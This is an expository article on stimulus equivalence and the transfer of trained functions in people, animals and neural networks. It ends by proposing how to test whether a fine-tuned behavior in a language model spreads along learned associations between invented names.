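# Transfer of trained dispositions along derived relations in language models

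## Relations, functions and the question put to language models

A person who learns to match item A with item B, and B with item C, will usually match C with A without being taught to. Psychologists call this stimulus equivalence. If the person then learns to respond in some way to one of the items, the response often extends to the other two. A similar question for language models is whether a behavior trained toward one thing extends to other things that the model connects with it only indirectly. The psychologists' experiments provide terms for this question and many of the controls needed to answer it well.

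### The reading experiment

The research goes back to an experiment that the American psychologist Murray Sidman published in 1971. The details here come from *O primeiro experimento* (Sidman, 2009), a Portuguese edition of that report with his later commentary. The participant, Kent, was a 17-year-old with a severe intellectual disability who lived in an institution. He could usually point to a picture of a cat when he heard "cat", and he could say "cat" when he saw the picture, but he could not read the printed word.

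Kent sat in front of a panel of nine windows. A picture or printed word appeared in the center window, or a loudspeaker played a spoken word. When he pressed the center window, eight choices lit up around it. He heard bells and received a piece of candy and a penny only if he pressed the correct one. In this procedure, which psychologists call matching-to-sample, the learner sees or hears a sample and chooses a comparison to go with it. Sidman used 20 three-letter words, among them *cat*, *hat* and *pie*.

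The experiment was built on two sets of 20 relations, one from spoken words to pictures and the other from spoken words to printed words. Kent already knew most of the first set. He had scored between 60 and 95 percent on it in four tests over the two years before the teaching began, and guessing among eight choices would give 12.5 percent. The laboratory taught him only the second set, in more than 15 hours of instruction over four weeks. He then matched printed words to pictures and pictures to printed words, almost 40 new relations in all, without being taught any of them. He could also read the printed words aloud.

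Later accounts blur the division between what Kent was taught and what he already knew. *Is Reference a Relation of Equivalence or Sameness?* (Plazas, 2025) counts all 40 base relations as trained. In a 2007 retelling quoted in the textbook chapter *Stimulus Equivalence*, Sidman wrote that his team taught the picture matches too, though he added that Kent already knew many of them. The 1971 report is clear that the teaching covered only the printed words. The difference matters because Kent knew half of the links that supported his reading before the experiment began, and a language model starts with many more.

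### Three tests and nine pairs

Sidman at first used "equivalence" loosely, for any items that a learner matched. He later recalled that when someone at a lecture asked him what he meant by it, he did not understand the question. The strict definition came in a 1982 paper by Sidman and Tailby, translated into Portuguese as *Discriminação condicional vs emparelhamento com o modelo* (Sidman and Tailby, 2006). The paper begins with an ambiguity in matching-to-sample. A learner who picks B1 when shown A1, and B2 when shown A2, follows the rule "if A1, then B1; if A2, then B2", but may or may not treat A1 and B1 as interchangeable. To find out, Sidman and Tailby made a test from each of the three properties that define an equivalence relation in mathematics.

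Reflexivity means matching an item to itself, A to A. The learner has to do this with new items and without reward, because a learner trained to match red with red and green with green may instead be matching red with "bright" and green with "dark". Symmetry means choosing A when shown B, after training only from A to B. Transitivity means choosing C when shown A, after training only from A to B and from B to C.

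The smallest case that allows all three tests has three items and two trained links. Three items make nine ordered pairs of sample and choice:

| Sample shown | Choose A | Choose B | Choose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | reflexivity | trained | transitivity |
| B | symmetry | reflexivity | trained |
| C | symmetry and transitivity combined | symmetry | reflexivity |

Training covers two of the nine pairs and leaves seven to derive. For *n* items joined by *n* − 1 trained links, there are *n*² − (*n* − 1) derived pairs, which comes to 13 for four items and 31 for six. When all of the derived relations hold, the items form an equivalence class. Experiments need at least two classes, A1-B1-C1 and A2-B2-C2, so that the learner has a wrong item to choose from. Plazas therefore counts 14 derived relations from four trained ones in the smallest experiment.

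Relational frame theory, a later school of behavioral psychology, extends the scheme from sameness to relations such as "opposite" and "more than". If A is more than B, then B is less than A, and this two-way inference is called mutual entailment. If B is also more than C, then A is more than C. Deriving a relation this way, by combining two or more trained ones, is called combinatorial entailment. The terms also appear in computer science, where Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) suggest in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* that a network with a suitable grasp of causal relations might plan by combinatorial entailment, connecting its present state to a goal.

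### What an item makes a learner do

Matching tests show which items a learner puts together, but not whether those items affect the learner in the same way. Psychologists use the word "function" for what an item makes a learner do or feel, such as press a key or become afraid. Critchfield, Barnes-Holmes and Dougher (2018), in *What Sidman Did*, illustrate the idea with a reaction-time experiment from 1926. A man learned to move his middle finger whenever a light flashed green. On a few surprise trials the experimenter showed him the printed word "green" instead, and his finger moved. The word had acquired the function of the light, though nobody had trained him to respond to the word and the two look nothing alike.

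Transfer of function occurs when a function trained to one item appears in response to a related item. Kent's reading aloud is another example. He already said "cat" when he saw the picture, and once the printed word had become related to the picture, he said "cat" when he saw the word. When the relation is not sameness, the function may change, which psychologists call transformation of function. For example, if a learner has come to fear A and then finds out that B is its opposite, B may calm the learner.

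Sidman and Tailby treated transfer almost as a matter of definition, holding that whatever affects one member of an equivalence class affects them all. Whether a given learner shows this transfer has to be tested, and the usual test has four steps.

1. Train the links, for example A to B and B to C.
2. Test the derived relations, without reward.
3. Train a function on one item only.
4. Present the other items, again without reward, and see whether the function appears.

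If the function fails to appear in step 4, an experimenter who skipped step 2 cannot tell whether the learner never related the items or related them without any effect on behavior. In people, the testing in step 2 may itself create the new relations, as Sidman and Tailby noted. This problem is easier to avoid with language models, because answering a question does not change the trained model and the next conversation can start from the same point.

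### Why direction matters

The choice of item in step 3 affects what a positive result means. If the learner has been trained on a single link from A to B, and the trainer attaches the new response to B, showing A can produce the response through forward steps alone, because A evokes B and B evokes the response. The learner doesn't need symmetry for this.

If the trainer attaches the response to A and then shows B, the learner can reach the response through A only if it has a link from B to A, the reverse of the trained one. This seldom causes trouble for people who pass symmetry tests, but it is central for language models because they often learn a link in one direction without the other. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

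B can also acquire the response without a reverse link. While the learner practices the response to A, A may evoke B every time, so that B is active when the reward arrives. The practice would then also train the response to B. When B appears later, it would produce the response directly, without first evoking A. The resulting behavior looks the same as transfer through a reverse link. The order of training can help separate the two, because if the learner practices the response to A before learning that A goes with B, A cannot have evoked B through that link during practice.

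Sidman and Tailby faced the direction problem in their own experiment. They taught eight children, aged five to seven, to choose printed Greek letters from two sets, B and C, on hearing the letters' names (A), and then to choose the C letters when shown letters from a third set, D. The trained links ran from A to B, A to C, and D to C. To get from D to B, a child can use the D-to-C link as taught but must reverse the A-to-C link. To get from B to D, the child must reverse the D-to-C link. An earlier study of a similar arrangement had tested only the first kind of route, so Sidman and Tailby tested both. Six of the eight children succeeded on both.

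One of the two who failed, a boy, had learned to choose the right C letter for each D letter almost without error. When the experimenters showed him a C letter and asked for the D letter, he scored 37 percent, close to chance with three choices. This suggests that he had learned the link in one direction only, but he may have been confused by the whole arrangement, because he also did badly on most of the other derived relations and the reversed trials disrupted his performance on the original ones.

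### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. The model takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Training thus reduces the sum of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) over all positions *t*, where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *p* is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it.

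The formula runs in one direction, from earlier text to later text. Suppose a training document contains the invented sentence "Tavik is the old name of Orlune". Training on it makes "Orlune" more probable after "Tavik is the old name of". Nothing in the formula directly makes "Tavik" more probable after a question about Orlune.

After pretraining, a model can continue text, and developers then train it further to shape how it behaves. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as examples of helpful answers, usually by the same next-token method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is the closest counterpart to Kent's candy and pennies, though the score only sets the size and direction of the adjustment and the model isn't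 given anything.

A trained model can use a fact stated in its prompt, the text it is currently reading, or one it learned in training. If the prompt contains both "Tavik is the old name of Orlune" and "Orlune lies on the river Besk", the model can use the two sentences together to work out which river runs past Tavik. If it learned the same facts in training, it has no sentences to look back at. The facts exist only as small changes spread over many weights, and a question has to trigger their recall. The difference is similar to that between reading from notes and answering from memory. It is less sharp when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because each fact it recalls and writes down becomes part of the text it is reading.

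An experiment that puts all the links in the prompt tests how well the model reasons about a text. An experiment can show whether a trained behavior spreads on its own only if both the links and the behavior are in the model's weights.

### From pigeonholes to prompts

The four-step test applies fairly directly to a language model. Researchers first train the model on documents stating that Tavik is the old name of Orlune. They then check that it can complete the link, and also test it in the other direction. Next, they fine-tune it to answer in rhyme whenever someone asks about Orlune. Finally, they ask about Tavik. To answer in rhyme, the model needs only the forward path, from Tavik to Orlune. To test the reverse path, they train the rhymes on Tavik and ask about Orlune.

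In this translation, a trained link becomes an association stored in the weights, and a function becomes a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain situations. Neither match is exact. A key press is one response to one item, but a disposition such as flattering the user or refusing a request can be expressed in many different sentences, and judging whether it has appeared can be subjective. Functions also include feelings, and an experimenter who reads a model's answers learns only about its behavior.

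The links between items also differ, because a sentence states how the items are related and matching-to-sample does not. Not every relation that a sentence can express supports the derivations in the nine-pair table. For example, "Rex is a dog" does not entail that a dog is Rex. Plazas argues that even the relation between a word and the thing it names is not reflexive, symmetrical or transitive, contrary to Sidman's view that words and their referents form equivalence classes. Whichever view is right, an experimenter who trains a model on "A is B" has to settle beforehand which other relations follow, or the model may fail a test for not deriving a relation that does not follow.

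The most awkward difference is that all the items share the model's weights. Fine-tuning a model to rhyme about Orlune may make it rhyme a little about everything, including Tavik, for reasons that have nothing to do with the link. Sidman faced a version of this objection in 1971. The journal *Science* rejected his report because a reviewer wanted evidence that Kent had not simply become better at such tasks in general, and asked for a comparison with words left out of the teaching. Sidman thought the demand misplaced, since Kent had only one try at each test item and got nearly all of them right immediately, which general practice could hardly explain. That is a good reply for Kent, but the reviewer's objection does hold for language models, so a test of transfer needs unrelated names to measure how far the behavior has spread without the link.

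### What a fair test has to rule out

Direct training is the simplest alternative explanation. To rule it out, the function must never have occurred together with the item on which it is tested, and the test must not teach the answer. Kent received candy for correct choices even during his tests. Later experimenters dropped the reward. In *Emotional Faces in Symbolic Relations*, Bortoloti, de Almeida and colleagues (2019) told their student participants on screen that the computer would no longer mark their choices, and only then tested the derived relations. With a model, the training documents can train the tested function directly, as they would if even a few of the texts about Tavik happened to rhyme.

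A response can also transfer between items because they are superficially similar. Someone who has learned to stop at a red light will probably stop at an orange one, without any derived relation being involved. For a language model, the similarity may be in topic, style or spelling. Two invented names that share a token, for example, share part of the model's input.

Associations that the learner already holds are harder to exclude. The man who moved his finger at the word "green" had known for most of his life what the word meant, so his experimenter had found transfer along a relation that the experiment did not create. Sidman and Tailby chose Greek letters because small children would not know them. Existing associations can imitate a derived relation, and they can also block one. The chapter *Stimulus Equivalence* describes a 1991 study in which Watt, Keenan, Barnes and Cairns trained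 links from Catholic names to nonsense syllables and from the syllables to Protestant emblems. People from outside Northern Ireland made the matches that the training implied. When shown the Union Jack, some participants who lived there chose a Protestant name instead of the Catholic one.

Matching tests have their own loophole, because a model can pass them by elimination. Carrillo, Yazidi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Reject Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Simulations*, used matching-to-sample tasks with several kinds of neural network, including transformers, the design behind today's language models. In some conditions, the wrong choices during training came from all the other classes, so a network learning to pick B1 for A1 was also learning to avoid C2, C3 and C4 when shown A1. When a later test offers C1, C2, C3 and C4 as choices for A1, the network can pick C1 by rejecting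 the other three, without having connected A1 with C1. Some networks scored high on the equivalence tests, especially in conditions of this kind, but so did a simple program that worked purely by association. Asking a model an open question closes this loophole because there are no listed options to eliminate.

Researchers can address several of these problems at once by comparing two copies of a model. They train the first on documents that link Tavik to Orlune, and the second on documents that link Tavik to another invented town. They then train both to rhyme about Orlune, using identical examples. Spelling, earlier associations and any general drift toward rhyme are the same in both copies, so if only the first rhymes about Tavik, the link to Orlune is the cause.

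## How a trained response spreads through a class of stimuli in people

### Fear, avoidance and reward

In people, fear of one item can spread to other items in its class. In *The transfer of respondent eliciting and extinction functions through stimulus equivalence classes*, Dougher, Augustson and colleagues (1994) used matching-to-sample to teach eight people two classes of four items each. They then paired one member of the first class with an electric shock and presented one member of the second class without a shock. Next, they showed the remaining items and measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats and is a common sign of fear. Six of the eight people reacted to the other members of the first class, although those items had never been paired with a shock. The second class served as a comparison, since a participant who was merely nervous should react to both classes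 alike.

Fear can also fade from a whole class at once. In a second experiment, Dougher's team paired all four members of one class with shocks in eight new participants, then repeatedly showed one of those items without the shock, a procedure called extinction. The other three items also stopped raising skin conductance, even though each had been paired with a shock. *A Comparison of "Direct" Versus "Derived" Extinction of Avoidance Responding* (Roche, Kanter and colleagues, 2008) reports that this happened in all eight participants. When the experimenters brought back the shock for the one item, the other members of its class raised skin conductance again. This result is harder to interpret than the spread of fear, because every item that had come with a shock belonged to the same class. A participant could simply have concluded that the shocks had stopped, and later that they had started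 again.

Avoidance spreads in a similar way. Augustson and Dougher (1997), as described by Roche and colleagues, taught eight people to avoid a shock by repeatedly pressing a key when one member of a class appeared. All eight also pressed the key for the other members. More elaborate behavior can transfer too. Wulfert and Hayes (1988), in *Transfer of a conditional ordering response through conditional equivalence classes*, taught eight adults to pick one item from each of two classes in a fixed order. The adults then put the other members of the classes in the same order without being taught to.

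An item can also become a reward or a punishment because another member of its class has become one. Hayes, Kohlenberg and Hayes (1991), in *The transfer of specific and general consequential functions*, taught nine people three classes of three abstract shapes. During a sorting task, they then paired some of the shapes with verbal feedback, so that the shapes themselves became rewards or punishments. For eight of the nine participants, other members of the same classes then also worked as rewards or punishments.

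A later experiment in the series added shapes that the participants had never seen. The participants treated even these as feedback of some kind when they appeared after a choice, so part of the effect was general. But whether a shape worked as a reward or a punishment depended on its class. Without the new shapes, the experimenters could not have separated the general effect from the transfer.

### When the relation changes the function

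Relations such as "opposite" and "more than" should change a function as it spreads.

To train such a relation, experimenters first have to give a meaningless cue a meaning. Roche and colleagues showed 20 adults a sample, such as a short line, below a row of exclamation marks or question marks. The participants chose from a short, a medium and a long line. For a short sample, the short line was correct under one cue and the long line under the other. Once the participants had learned to treat the cues as "same" and "opposite", the experimenters used them to teach that the nonsense syllable A1 was the same as B1 and C1, and the opposite of B2 and C2. A participant can derive from this that B1 is the same as C1, and that B2 is the same as C2 because both are the opposite of A1.

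The experimenters then taught the participants that an unpleasant photograph, such as one of a mutilated body, tended to follow B1 and that a pleasant one tended to follow B2. Pressing a key prevented the photograph from appearing. Participants who learned to press for B1 but not B2 also pressed for C1 but not C2, although no photograph had ever followed either C syllable. Roche and colleagues then extinguished the avoidance, using only the B syllables with some participants and only the C syllables with others. Most participants in both groups also stopped pressing for the syllable left out of their extinction training. Extinguishing the response to a syllable that had acquired its function only by derivation could therefore weaken the response to the directly trained syllable.

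In an earlier experiment of this kind, which Dymond and colleagues published in 2007, a comparison group learned to avoid B1 but had no training in how the syllables were related. These participants did not show the expected pattern with the C syllables. Of those who had the relational training and learned to avoid B1, all but one showed it. This is close to comparing two copies of a language model when only one has learned the link.

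However, participants may not need to understand opposition to produce these results. In 2018, Alonso-Alvarez and Perez-Gonzalez argued that equivalence and exclusion could account for all earlier demonstrations of derived sameness and opposition. On this view, a participant might sort the syllables into two groups, A1-B1-C1 and B2-C2, and take "opposite" to mean "choose from the other group". Roche and colleagues had tried to rule out the simplest form of exclusion by adding a third syllable to every training choice, so that rejecting the matching syllable still left two options. Stewart, Dymond and Roche published a reply to the 2018 argument, and the dispute remains unresolved.

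Comparative relations are harder to explain in terms of sameness. *The (not so) strange death of stimulus equivalence* (Barnes-Holmes, Hayes and Roche, 2001) describes an experiment by Dymond and Barnes (1995) in which participants derived that C1 was the same as B1, B2 was less than B1 and C2 was more than B1. The experimenters then used reward to link B1 with making one response. Without further training, participants linked C1 with one response, B2 with none and C2 with two. No stimulus in the set already had the functions that B2 and C2 acquired, so participants could not have copied them.

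Dougher, Hamilton and colleagues (2007), in *Transformation of the discriminative and eliciting functions of generalized relational stimuli*, found the same kind of change in fear. They taught undergraduates to choose the smallest of three items when they saw abstract shape A, the middle one when they saw shape B, and the largest when they saw shape C. They then paired only B with mild shocks. Six of the eight students in the experimental group reacted less to A than to B, and more to C than to B, although C had never been paired with a shock.

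The strong reaction to C is the clearest example of transformation of function. A student who treats C as "more than B" can expect a bigger shock from C than from B. If C had only reminded the students of B, they might have feared it as much as B, but they would have had no reason to fear it more.

The experimenters had not trained "C is more than B" directly. The order came from the sizes that each shape had cued the students to choose, so the cue for "largest" may have been more exciting to begin with. In a second experiment, the experimenters used shape A to establish a size order among four colored circles that were equally large, and then trained the students to press a key at a steady rate for one of the middle circles. Five of the six students pressed more slowly for the "smaller" circle and faster for the "larger" one. This makes it less likely that the shapes themselves caused the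 effect, but the experiment measured key presses, not fear.

### Cues that decide what transfers

Something must limit which functions transfer between members of a class, and when. If every function spread to every member, people would treat all the members alike, but someone who knows that the word "cake" goes with cake does not try to eat the word.

One limit on transfer may be that an item keeps a function it already has. In *Emergent Untrained Combined Functions in Equivalence Classes* (2025), a class consisted of a nonsense syllable and pictures of a blue disc and a green disc. The experimenters gave participants boxes of colored discs and told them to respond as they felt appropriate. The participants put blue discs on the blue picture and green discs on the green picture. Seven of the eight put both colors on the syllable, which had no color of its own. The loose instruction may have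 encouraged them to guess what the experimenters wanted, but the two pictures did not simply exchange functions.

Relational frame theory explains the limits of this spread mainly by context. According to *Recent Developments in RFT Encourage Interbehavioral Field-Based Views of Human Language*, the theory distinguishes cues that determine how items are related from cues that determine which of their functions matter. For example, the word "lemon" is related to the fruit in both "imagine biting into a lemon" and "how do you spell lemon?", but the first may make a person's mouth water and the second probably will not, because only the first calls up the taste.

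Cues can also change which items belong together. In another experiment, Hayes and colleagues taught three people six classes whose membership depended on a cue. For two of the three, the same shape worked as a reward under one cue and as a punishment under another, depending on which class it was in.

People can even apply such a cue without having learned it in the laboratory. Kohlenberg, Hayes and Hayes (1991, *The transfer of contextual control over equivalence classes through equivalence classes*) used three male and three female first names to control which items went together. When they substituted six new names, participants still grouped the items according to whether the name was male or female. The experiment had taught participants nothing about the new names, so they must have relied on what they already knew. The researchers offered this as a possible model of social stereotyping.

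Because of contextual control, an experimenter who finds no transfer may only have tested an item under the wrong cue.

### Testing the relations first, and failures to transfer

In *Transfer of function and prior derived-relations testing*, Doughty and Best examined whether transfer depends on the derived relations being tested first, as they are in the four-step test. They trained 16 college students to match A with B and A with C. Half then took a test of the derived relations between B and C, and the other half did not. All 16 next learned to respond differently to B1 and B2 to avoid losing money. Only the group that had taken the test reliably gave the corresponding responses to C1 and C2.

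In this arrangement, a student who sees C1 has to go back from C1 to A1, against the direction of training, and then forward to B1. The test may have given the students their first occasion to make that connection. But Hayes and colleagues found transfer in three of four people before any formal equivalence test. Together, the results suggest that testing can make transfer more likely but is not required for it, though both experiments were small and they trained different functions.

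A learner can also show transfer without passing a matching test afterwards. Smeets, Barnes and Roche (1997), in *Functional Equivalence in Children*, taught 20 children aged four and five to put cards A1 and B1 in one place on a board, and A2 and B2 in another. They then taught the children new places for A1 and A2 only. When tested, 18 children remembered both sets of placements, and 15 of these also moved B1 and B2 to the new places. Only 11 of the 15 later matched A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, so four had transferred the response without matching the items. None of the children who failed to transfer the response matched the items.

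Older children did better on the transfer test. Four of the six youngest children who remembered the placements showed transfer, as did five of the six in the middle group and all six of the oldest. The two children who had forgotten the original placements performed at chance, as one would expect if the children used the shared placement to connect the cards.

Among adults, the reasons for failure are less clear. Often one or two participants in a group of eight do not show the effect, but such groups are too small to estimate how common these failures are. One known obstacle is the functions that stimuli already have. According to *Reflecting upon Similarities and Differences among the IAT, the IRAP*, people may be less likely to form a class that joins flowers with unpleasant items than one that joins flowers with pleasant items. The Northern Irish participants who did not match Catholic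 names with Protestant emblems may have faced a stronger form of this obstacle.

### Reversing the trained links

If derived relations depend on the trained links, changing the links should change the relations. Suppose a person learns A1-B1, A2-B2, A1-C1 and A2-C2, and then derives that B1 goes with C1. The experimenter then reverses half of the training by rewarding the choice of C2 for A1 and C1 for A2. C2 should now lead back to A1, and C1 to A2, by symmetry. B1 should now go with C2, and B2 with C1, by symmetry and transitivity combined.

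Carol Pilgrim and Mark Galizio used reversals of this kind in several experiments during the 1990s. *Reversal of equivalence relations* (Smeets, Akpinar and colleagues, 2003) reports that in these and other researchers' experiments, the symmetry relations frequently reversed along with the trained links, but the relations between B and C often stayed the same or were only partly disrupted. Some researchers concluded that a relation between B and C can become independent of the links the learner derived it from. With five young children, reversal mostly led to inconsistent choices, and only two showed even limited signs of forming the new classes.

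Smeets and colleagues suspected that details of the procedure were responsible. They trained 16 five-year-old Dutch children to match two colors with four shapes, checked that all the derived relations had appeared, and then reversed some of the trained links. All 16 children reversed the symmetry relations, and 14 also reversed the relations between B and C. Teenagers and young adults then did the same, as did four high school students who pointed at their choices instead of placing cards on them. The experimenters later made their procedure more like Pilgrim and Galizio's, and most participants still reversed everything when tested after the new training was complete.

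The results were less regular when participants were tested before they had finished learning the reversed links. Most still changed their B-to-C choices with the usual reversal procedure, but most did not with a variant that made them choose between two items from the same original class. Old derived relations can therefore survive a change in the links, but they don't always, even though Pilgrim and Galizio's results might suggest that they do. Retraining the link behind a derived relation and checking that the link has changed may not be enough to remove the relation.

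### Three accounts of equivalence

Sidman came to regard equivalence as basic, meaning that no simpler learning process explains it. In his theory, reward makes all parts of a rewarded event equivalent to one another. *Mediated Generalization and Stimulus Equivalence* points out that these parts include the response. If a person learns to press a key for A1, and A1 is already equivalent to B1, the key press joins the class and B1 can produce it too, so transfer of function needs no separate explanation.

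According to Smeets, Barnes and Roche, Sidman treated shared functions and equivalence in 1989 as different phenomena that might or might not occur together, but had withdrawn the distinction by 1994. His later view implies that children who transfer a response between two cards should also match the cards. The four children who did not are evidence against it, although a four-year-old may fail a matching test for other reasons, such as not understanding the new task.

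Relational frame theory treats relating as something people learn to do. *Reconstructing RFT through the Lens of the Interbehavioral Field* compares it to other behavior learned through reward, except that it develops over many different examples. A child might be praised for pointing to a ball when they hear "ball", and also for saying "ball" when they see one. After enough practice with different words, the child can learn a new word in one direction and use it in the other. Practice with "opposite" and "more than" would produce those relations in the same way. This account has the advantage of covering transformation of function, which equivalence alone does not.

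Experiments with adults can't easily test how people learn to relate stimuli, because adults have had many years of practice. Most experimenters first use physical features such as size or length to teach cues for "opposite" or "more than". In *Derived asymmetric and transitive relations using the go/no‐go procedure with compound stimuli*, Modenesi and Debert (2026) did this with four university students, using red and blue backgrounds as the cues. All four derived the expected relations, and three more students then did so without the preliminary training. This result is consistent with relational frame theory if the students already knew the relations before the experiment and only had to work out which one each color stood for.

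A third account attributes equivalence to naming. Pauline Horne and Fergus Lowe argued in 1996 that people pass equivalence tests by naming the items, aloud or silently. If someone calls both A1 and B1 "the pointy one", either shape can bring the name to mind, and the name then brings the other shape to mind. Someone who has learned to fear one of the shapes may therefore fear the other. If this account is right, transfer should weaken when people cannot name the items. Whether learners without language can form equivalence classes is therefore important evidence for judging all three accounts.

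### The objection from pairings

The training itself may offer a simpler explanation of transfer. During matching-to-sample, B1 appears as the correct choice after A1, so the learner sees the two together many times. Ivan Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal that regularly preceded food. The psychologist François Tonneau argued in 2001 that pairings of this kind, rather than membership in an equivalence class, could explain why functions transfer.

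Barnes-Holmes and colleagues accepted that pairings might explain transitivity, where each step follows the direction of training. Their main objection was that Tonneau had left symmetry unexplained. If a person learns A-B and A-C, and a function then passes from C to B, some link seems to have worked backward. Conditioning is usually weak when the signal comes after the event it is supposed to predict.

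However, a reverse link may not be necessary here. If A already brings B to mind when A appears with C, the thought of B comes just before C and can become a signal for it. Peter Urcuioli, who helped propose this explanation, noted that it should work only if the person learns A-B before A-C. Barnes-Holmes and colleagues replied that many experiments mix A-B and A-C training from the start, and people still derive the relations.

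*Function transfer in human operant experiments* tested the effect of pairings directly. In one experiment, people saw A with B and A with C, and a function then passed from C to B. In another, transfer occurred even though the participants talked continuously while they watched the pairings. These results support Tonneau, and they also count against the naming account if, as seems likely, the talking kept participants from silently naming the items. Charles Catania, in *The roles of responses and stimuli in functional equivalence*, objected to Tonneau's emphasis on pairings because rewarding responses can also lead different items to produce the same response, so pairings need not be the cause every time transfer occurs.

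Transformation of function is harder for the objection to explain. In the experiment by Dymond and Barnes, B2 and C2 had both been associated with B1, yet one came to be linked with zero responses and the other with two. Barnes-Holmes and colleagues describe another case that the number of pairings cannot explain. Barnes, Hegarty and Smeets taught people four classes of three items, then showed them B1 and C1 together as a single sample. The choices were B2 with C2 or A1 with C4. Training had paired A1 with both B1 and C1, so association alone favored A1 with C4. The participants chose B2 with C2, apparently because those two items belonged together in the same way as B1 and C1.

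Even so, people may not need rewards or choices to learn how items are related. In later experiments, college students who had only looked at pairs of items showing difference or identity responded differently to items they saw afterwards. So exposure can produce some transformation of function, but the students had to notice how the items in each pair were related, which they could not have learned just by counting which items appeared together.

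## Which learners pass equivalence tests: children, animals and neural networks

Most of the people in these experiments could talk, and the adults had spent years learning how words and things go together. Very young children, animals and neural networks lack some or all of that background, so their results can help show which parts matter. If equivalence depends on naming, learners without language should fail the tests. If it depends on practice in relating things, they might pass after the right training. If it is as basic as Sidman thought, they should pass without language or that practice.

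### Children with and without language

In a much-cited 1986 study, Devany, Hayes and Nelson tested four typically developing children, four children with learning disabilities who had some language, and four with learning disabilities who had none. Only the eight children with language derived the transitive relations, according to *A Neurocomputational Approach to Trained and Transitive Relations in Equivalence Classes* (Tovar and Westermann, 2017).

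Barnes and colleagues report that among the children with disabilities, the result depended on language and not on age, and that Devany's team urged caution in interpreting it. Children without any language may also have more severe disabilities in other respects. Tovar and Westermann point out that a single underlying problem could have kept these children from both learning to talk and deriving relations.

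Teaching children names for the items tests the role of language more directly. Barnes and colleagues describe a 1990 study by Dugdale and Lowe in which children who had failed an equivalence test soon passed after learning to name the items. Results were mixed in *Naming of Stimuli in Equivalence Class Formation in Children* (Granerud and Arntzen, 2021), which tested two four-year-olds, Pete and Joe, who had failed to learn one of the trained links in 600 trials. Pete first learned shared names for items and formed equivalence classes on the second round of training and testing. He formed them again later, after learning a separate name for each item. Joe started with separate names, and in that condition he learned all the trained links but did not form the classes. Shared names may help more than separate ones, but this is uncertain because the study had only two children, who went through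 the conditions in different orders.

Practice in relating things may also help learners pass equivalence tests. Luciano and colleagues taught a 19-month-old girl, who knew few words, to match various objects to sounds and sounds to objects. She then passed an equivalence test with new items. Relational frame theory predicts this result, but as Tovar and Westermann note, the experiment had no control condition, so she might have passed without the practice.

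### Why animals fail symmetry

Pigeons and monkeys can learn the trained links in matching-to-sample, but they usually fail the tests of derived relations. *A New Approach to the Formation of Equivalence Classes in Pigeons*, by Jitsumori, Siemann and colleagues, summarizes a long series of attempts to find these relations in animals. Pigeons have generally shown neither symmetry nor transitivity. One of four pigeons passed a transitivity test in 1994, but the same researchers found no further evidence in later studies. Monkeys showed transitivity in one study but not in another. One chimpanzee showed transitivity only after direct training in symmetry. In another study, one of three chimpanzees showed symmetry, but the effect soon disappeared with repeated testing.

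An animal can fail an equivalence test for reasons unrelated to its ability to derive relations. Experimenters can tell a student that the computer will stop marking answers, but they cannot tell a monkey, which may stop responding when the rewards stop. Experimenters therefore mix unrewarded test trials with rewarded ones, as *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* explains.

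The layout of the task can also mislead an animal. The sample usually appears in the center, with the choices on either side. A symmetry test swaps the items' roles and therefore their places, so a pigeon may have to respond to a red light in a position where it has never seen one. A person would probably ignore the change, but a pigeon may treat red in the center and red on the left as different things. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* describes an experiment in which researchers varied the positions of samples and choices throughout training to remove this problem, but the pigeons still failed the symmetry test.

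### Animals that passed

The best-known exception is Rio, a California sea lion that Ronald Schusterman and David Kastak studied in Santa Cruz. Discover's *Rio, the Logical Sea Lion* describes her as the first nonhuman animal known to show equivalence. Schusterman concluded that equivalence is more basic than language and may have been one of the abilities that language evolved from, a view close to Sidman's.

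However, Schusterman and Kastak had already taught Rio reversed and combined matches directly with some sets of pictures before the decisive tests, which used other sets. Her success is therefore good evidence that equivalence does not require language, but it does not show that equivalence can emerge without prior training. She may also have been an unusually good learner. Cook (2021), in *Mind of a Sea Lion*, describes sea lions as flexible and intensely focused on their tasks, and notes that researchers have studied only a few of them.

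A beluga whale named Nack is another exception. According to *Spontaneous establishing of cross-modal stimulus equivalence in a beluga whale*, he chose the correct figures for four objects in tests without rewards. When the experimenters introduced two of the objects, a bucket and a boot, he could have found the right figure by ruling out those he already knew. He later chose correctly when all four objects appeared in random order, which is harder to do by elimination, although he may have remembered his earlier choices. Nack had already taken symmetry tests with a fin and a mask.

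Some pigeons have shown symmetry too. Frank and Wasserman showed pigeons two pictures, one after the other, and rewarded pecks at the second only if the two belonged together. Some of the pigeons also had identity trials, in which a picture followed by itself counted as a match. According to *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, these pigeons were more likely than the others to treat a trained pair as a match when it appeared in reverse order.

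Peter Urcuioli proposed an explanation. He suggested that a pigeon may treat the same picture as two different items, depending on whether it comes first or second. Suppose training rewards picture X followed by picture A. The pigeon has then learned to put "X first" with "A second". A symmetry test asks about "A first" and "X second", which are new items as far as the pigeon is concerned. The identity trials supply the missing connections:

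- The trained pair joins "X first" with "A second".
- X followed by X joins "X first" with "X second".
- A followed by A joins "A first" with "A second".

If rewarded pairs that share an item merge into one class, all four items end up in the same class, including "A first" and "X second", so the pigeon should respond when A comes before X.

This theory also predicts, surprisingly, that symmetry should emerge when the extra trials reward pigeons for responding when two pictures differ. Suppose the pigeons learn X followed by A and Y followed by B, and the extra trials reward responses to pairs such as X followed by Y or A followed by B. The overlaps again put "A first" with "X second". Campos and colleagues found symmetry after training of this kind, which makes it less likely that the identity trials had worked by teaching the pigeons a general idea of sameness.

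Urcuioli and Swisher found symmetry again in later experiments with identity training, but Bruce and colleagues and Prichard and colleagues reported contrary results. Even the pigeons that showed symmetry had not derived every relation from a few trained links, because the experimenters had taught them the identity matches directly. In Sidman and Tailby's scheme, those matches should also emerge without training.

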